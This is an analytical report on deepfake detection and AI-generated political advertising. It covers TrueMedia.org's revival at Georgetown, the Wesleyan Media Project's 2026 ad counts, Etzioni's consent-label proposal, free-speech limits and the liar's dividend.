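Farid remained confident in his full investigations, but they take time. He told a class at Berkeley that the half-life of an average social media post was under 90 seconds and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". TrueMedia was much faster, at a minute or two per item, but by Farid's figure an average post would still have been near or past its half-life when the verdict arrived, and someone first had to become suspicious and submit it.

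### What Etzioni advised instead

Etzioni had acknowledged many of these limits in 2024. He told Marketplace in June that a detector that was always right was "virtually impossible" because the generators kept improving. People spreading disinformation could also deliberately add background noise or lower the resolution. He argued that an imperfect verdict was still useful, like a weather forecast.

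The comparison works only if the scores are calibrated. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain is useful because it rains on about nine in ten such days. TrueMedia did not publish figures on how often items that scored 90% turned out to be fake. That frequency would also depend on the share of fakes among the items checked, so a score that was reliable for journalists' submissions could mislead someone checking ordinary posts.

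Etzioni treated the tool as a secondary defence. "The first, second and third defense has to be media literacy and appropriate skepticism," he told GeekWire in the weeks before the election. He also said AI was "clearly a net negative" in the fight against disinformation, although his organisation used AI in that fight.

On Aleph's podcast, he conceded that many people would never use TrueMedia and described how he judged posts himself. When a post made him angry or upset, he slowed down and asked how he could persuade himself that it was genuine. Before considering whether to believe it, he then checked whether he knew who had actually shared it, since anyone can put a CNN logo on a video.

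This advice has held up better than the detectors because it doesn't depend on spotting a flaw in the picture. Someone who traces a video to a stranger's account has a reason for doubt even if the fake is perfect. The same check can expose an old clip with a new caption. But it takes more effort than pasting a link into a detector, and it may not settle anything when a genuine recording comes from an anonymous source. Scepticism can also do harm, because a public that doubts everything will doubt true recordings too. Etzioni recognised this problem, telling Aleph that the biggest effect of deepfakes was to undermine people's confidence that they know what is real.

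## 2025 and 2026: the revival at Georgetown and the AI advertisements of the midterms

In 2025 Georgetown University, in Washington, took over the technology that TrueMedia.org had released when it closed. Two directors at its McCourt School of Public Policy, Lisa Singh of the Massive Data Institute and Michelle De Mooy of the Tech & Public Policy centre, would oversee the work, according to the school's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School*. Sejin Paik, a former TrueMedia product manager who had become a postdoctoral fellow at the institute, would lead the work with users. Paik brought first-hand knowledge of who had used the service and what they wanted from it. Etzioni, who had recently helped launch Vercept, a Seattle AI start-up, became an informal adviser, GeekWire reported.

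The date of the handover is uncertain. GeekWire covered the announcement in 2025 and expected the service to return "later this year", so Georgetown must have made its plans public well before the end of the year. But TrueMedia's own history says that Georgetown stepped in during December 2025, as the original nonprofit prepared to close. The nonprofit may have formally closed and transferred its remaining assets then, or the date may be a mistake for December 2024, just before the old website shut down.

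The relaunch took longer than planned. In May 2026 TrueMedia's *How It Works* still offered a waiting list for a closed beta, a trial version for selected users. By 23 November TrueMedia had announced that the new platform was live, though it still asked visitors to its website to request beta access. The announcement is undated, but it appears above an entry for Etzioni's column of 25 October. If the newest entries come first, the launch came at most nine days before the midterm elections of 3 November, and possibly after them. TrueMedia was working again in late 2026, but it was less open than the old service, which had admitted anyone from September 2024.

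### How the new platform differs

At the end of October 2026, the platform checked images and audio, and TrueMedia's *Tools* listed video as still to come. This was a serious gap because the election's AI advertising was largely video, and users could at best have submitted the soundtrack.

Users can also paste in a passage of text, and the platform assesses whether it is true or false. Etzioni had kept the old TrueMedia out of fact-checking. The new check could help with the plain-text rumours that the old service could not analyse after the Trump shooting. It could also help with some cheap fakes, since a user can check a genuine picture and its false caption separately.

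Checking whether text is true, however, is a different task from detecting AI. The wording of a sentence does not show whether it is true, so the checker needs outside evidence and has to decide which evidence to trust. TrueMedia says it is nonpartisan and does not "adjudicate political viewpoints", but it may find this position hard to maintain when it checks campaign claims.

The other large change is in human review. At the old service, analysts corrected mistakes after users had received the automatic verdict. TrueMedia says a person now checks every decision a model makes. The user receives a combined confidence score, the output of each detector, a statement of uncertainty and notes from an in-house forensics team. Reviewers should be able to catch many of the false alarms that compression and background noise used to cause.

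They also make the service slower, and their cost rises with every new user. The old website handled a little over 200 items a day. If each took a reviewer ten minutes, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time people with no days off. That workload would be a good reason to limit access.

TrueMedia has also reversed its policy on secrecy. In 2024 it withheld its methods so that forgers could not study them. The Georgetown project describes its methods as open to inspection and promises to report its accuracy and known limits. This should make claims like the old 90% figure easier for outsiders to check, but it will also help forgers learn what the detectors look for.

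### What a university does not pay for

The University at Buffalo hosts a similar free service, DeepFake-o-meter, which runs open-source detectors on images, video and audio. Fact-checkers at the Indian site Vishvas News used it in December 2025, and those at the news agency AFP used it on a deepfake video in January 2026. In November 2025 the developers added five more detection methods, including DIRE, the image detector that TrueMedia's engineers had tried first and found expensive to run.

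Buffalo's service has a cheaper design than Georgetown's because it leaves users to interpret the detectors' results. Its developers warn that the detectors are research prototypes that may give inaccurate or inconsistent results, and they accept no responsibility for errors. The warning is justified, since open-source detectors did little better than guessing on TrueMedia's benchmark. Ordinary users may treat a score as conclusive instead of weighing it with other evidence, as a professional fact-checker can.

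A university avoids some of the problems that closed the original TrueMedia, because it doesn't need the service to make a profit and has no reason to stop after an election. It also has staff and students whose research overlaps with the work. TrueMedia's team at Georgetown includes faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a doctoral student and volunteer labellers. De Mooy argued in the McCourt School of Public Policy's announcement that universities had to act because federal law on deepfakes had stalled.

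Georgetown has given the project a more durable home, but someone still has to pay for servers, any commercial detectors, and the people who review results and repair the software. Academic careers also reward new methods more than maintenance, and students leave. The project still relies on Camp.org, the foundation that funded the original service, and it also asks the public for donations, funding and technical resources.

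### The advertisements of 2026

While Georgetown was rebuilding the service, American campaigns began buying AI-made advertisements on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted them three times in 2026 and published the results in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) and *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood (2026) gives further details of the October count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

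| Published | Ads found | Spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The last count ran to 11 October and found AI advertisements in 34 states. For the whole 2024 campaign, the group had identified less than $50,000 of such spending. After the 2026 midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total from Poynter, a journalism institute, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

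Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, linked the difference between the parties to Republican leaders' praise of AI, which he said makes their voters more likely to accept it in an ad (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

Some of the growth during 2026 reflects better searching. The researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and had student coders watch for signs of AI, and the coding had just begun in May. But most of the increase is probably real. Of the 33 ads in the first count, 20 had first appeared since the beginning of April, and better searching could not plausibly explain a rise from $50,000 to $137 million.

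The decline in disclosure is harder to interpret. Ads with disclaimers are easy to find, so the first count probably overrepresented them. As the coders found more unlabelled ads, the share with a disclaimer would have fallen even if campaigns had not changed their behaviour. Even 27% is probably too high, because the ads still missing from the count are mostly unlabelled.

These figures also include more than deepfakes. An ad counts if AI made any part of it, and Rogelberg notes that this part can be anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. Some ads were clearly not meant to look real. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* compares the cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, to memes.

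The spending figure is the tracking firm AdImpact's estimate of what sponsors paid to show the ads, not to make them. It averages about $620,000 an ad. Sponsors with that much money could easily have hired actors, which is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about the cost of deception. But AI let them reproduce the opponent's own face and voice, which an actor could not do.

### One advertisement

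*AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, an Associated Press story (Goldin, 2026), describes a 43-second video for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. In it, AI-generated versions of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor whom Blakeman was trying to unseat, introduce themselves as they stroll through a park. Their conversation makes both of them look bad, and a voiceover calls Hochul a "political delusion pill".

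Small text saying that Blakeman's campaign paid for the video stays on screen throughout. Nothing in the video mentions AI, although New York law requires political communications to disclose its use. In August the state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's use of AI in his ads. The campaign defended the disputed ad as satire, Axios reports.

In 2024 Etzioni advised people to find out who had shared a post before believing it, and that advice would have worked well here. The sponsor's name is on the screen, so a viewer who reads it knows that Hochul's opponent wrote her lines. A detector would have added only that the pictures were AI-made, which the campaign could have been required to state anyway. New York had a disclosure rule and a way to identify the sponsor, but no way to make the sponsor comply before voters saw the ad.

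Other ads mixed real and invented material. In Texas, an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writing in a Bible with a crayon and talking about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Axios reports that the script combined remarks Talarico had made, with some of the wording changed and some of the context removed. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate but would not show viewers which words were Talarico's.

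Outside groups made similar ads. PolitiFact describes one from Citizens for Sanity, in which a lifelike Talarico preaches in the street while a woman hurries three children past. Viewers learn less about the sponsor from a name like that than from a candidate's name. Texas's law against deepfakes of candidates applies only in the 30 days before an election.

### Etzioni's proposal

In his GeekWire column, Etzioni responded to the October count by writing that the AI political ads he had predicted had arrived, but from American campaigns rather than foreign operatives. According to the headline, most voters cannot spot the fakes. Etzioni proposed that if the person shown did not agree to appear, the ad must carry a plain-language label or not air.

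The ads match only part of Etzioni's forecast. He was right that AI would become a common tool of political persuasion, although it happened two years after the election he had warned about. But he had mainly described fakes presented as recordings of real events, and he feared an attack just before a vote. An ad that names the campaign behind it is less likely to cause a sudden panic, and there is somebody to hold responsible for it.

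That makes Etzioni's rule better suited to these ads than a detector would be. Consent is also a clearer test than deception, because an election board only has to decide whether Hochul agreed to appear, not whether viewers would be fooled. The rule does not prohibit the AI-made handshake or a candidate cloning his own voice because he has laryngitis.

Voters may want a stricter rule than Etzioni's. Greenwood reports a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. And 84% objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate, which Etzioni's rule would allow without a label.

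A label also has to be clear. One of the pictures at the top of Etzioni's column shows the politician Mike Mazzei hugging Hillary Clinton under the words "Clinton Lover". The label "This scene never happened" would be much harder to misunderstand than "AI-generated", which could mean that someone had merely improved the lighting.

More than 30 states already had laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and disclaimers were the most common requirement. Yet nearly three-quarters of the ads in the Wesleyan group's October count had no disclaimer. Some of those ads were probably legal, because they ran in states without such a law or did not meet its definition of deceptive. Still, another labelling rule will achieve little unless someone enforces it before election day, because campaigns may be willing to pay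 a fine that arrives later.

#### Free speech

American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and a compulsory label makes speakers add words they did not choose. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after a lawsuit by Christopher Kohls, who had made the fake Kamala Harris video that Elon Musk shared. The judge objected in part that the label, at the size the law required, would have filled the entire screen.

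Satire is the hardest case. Axios notes that many states are more lenient towards ads that are clearly satirical, but this lets any sponsor try claiming satire as a defence, as the dispute in New York shows. Etzioni's consent test would close that loophole, but nearly every AI parody of a politician in an ad would then need a label, because politicians rarely agree to be mocked. That burden seems tolerable, since a short label would leave the joke intact and alert the few people who didn't realise it was a joke.

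Keeping unlabelled ads off the air is harder to justify. Federal law forbids broadcast stations to censor ads by legally qualified candidates, so a station could not simply have refused Blakeman's ad. Stations have more freedom to reject ads from outside groups, and websites can refuse either kind.

#### Whether labels change minds

The Express Tribune (2026) reports research suggesting that disclaimers do not prevent false ads from persuading voters. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, explained to Axios that people who see a public figure doing something bad may keep the negative feeling even when they know the scene is synthetic. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an ad as AI and still absorb its misinformation.

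This is an old feature of political advertising. A label can correct a viewer's belief about what happened without changing how the viewer feels about the candidate. To measure both effects, researchers would have to show the same ad to two randomly chosen groups, one with a label and one without, and then ask viewers separately whether the event was real and what they thought of the person in it. If labels corrected only the factual belief, they would still be worth having, but the campaign that paid for the ad would keep much of the benefit.

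Labels can do almost nothing about anonymous fakes. Whoever made the fake recording in Slovakia would not have added one, and neither would a foreign intelligence service. The Express Tribune notes that many state laws apply only to political campaigns, not to ordinary social media users who spread the same material. Labels could even help anonymous forgers, because voters who learn to expect a label on AI-made media may find a fake without one more authentic. Detectors are therefore still useful when nobody admits to having made a video, although their mistakes are also hardest to correct in those cases.

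### The liar's dividend

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Axios that the main harm was that bad actors could dismiss something real as another deepfake, rather than that people would be duped. This is called the liar's dividend, and ads that fool nobody can still increase it by reminding voters how easily anyone can fake a politician.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose people believe that 1% of embarrassing recordings are fake, and that politicians deny every fake and 80% of genuine recordings. After a denial, a reasonable listener should put the chance that the recording is fake at just over 1%. If people come to believe that 30% are fake, the chance after a denial is about 35%. The denial is weak evidence in both cases, and the liar benefits because the audience already expects fakes.

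Persily's view that this is the greater harm is a judgement, but other researchers describe a similar risk. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to believe nothing, which would make it hard to vote based on facts.

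Labelling fakes does not prove that an unlabelled recording is real. If nearly every AI-made ad carried a label, a missing label would be some evidence that an ad was real, but when 27% are labelled, it means very little. A detector that reliably passed genuine recordings would be more useful, but the best commercial video model in TrueMedia's benchmark wrongly flagged about a fifth of them as fake.

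The Paxton ad gave its target, Talarico, this kind of opening. He answered that "they are lying about a candidate in this race", and he had good grounds, since the video was synthetic and had changed some of his words. But he had made many of the underlying remarks, and a voter who heard only that the video was fake could easily conclude that he had not. Kreps thought Paxton would probably have done better to present only the real quotations.
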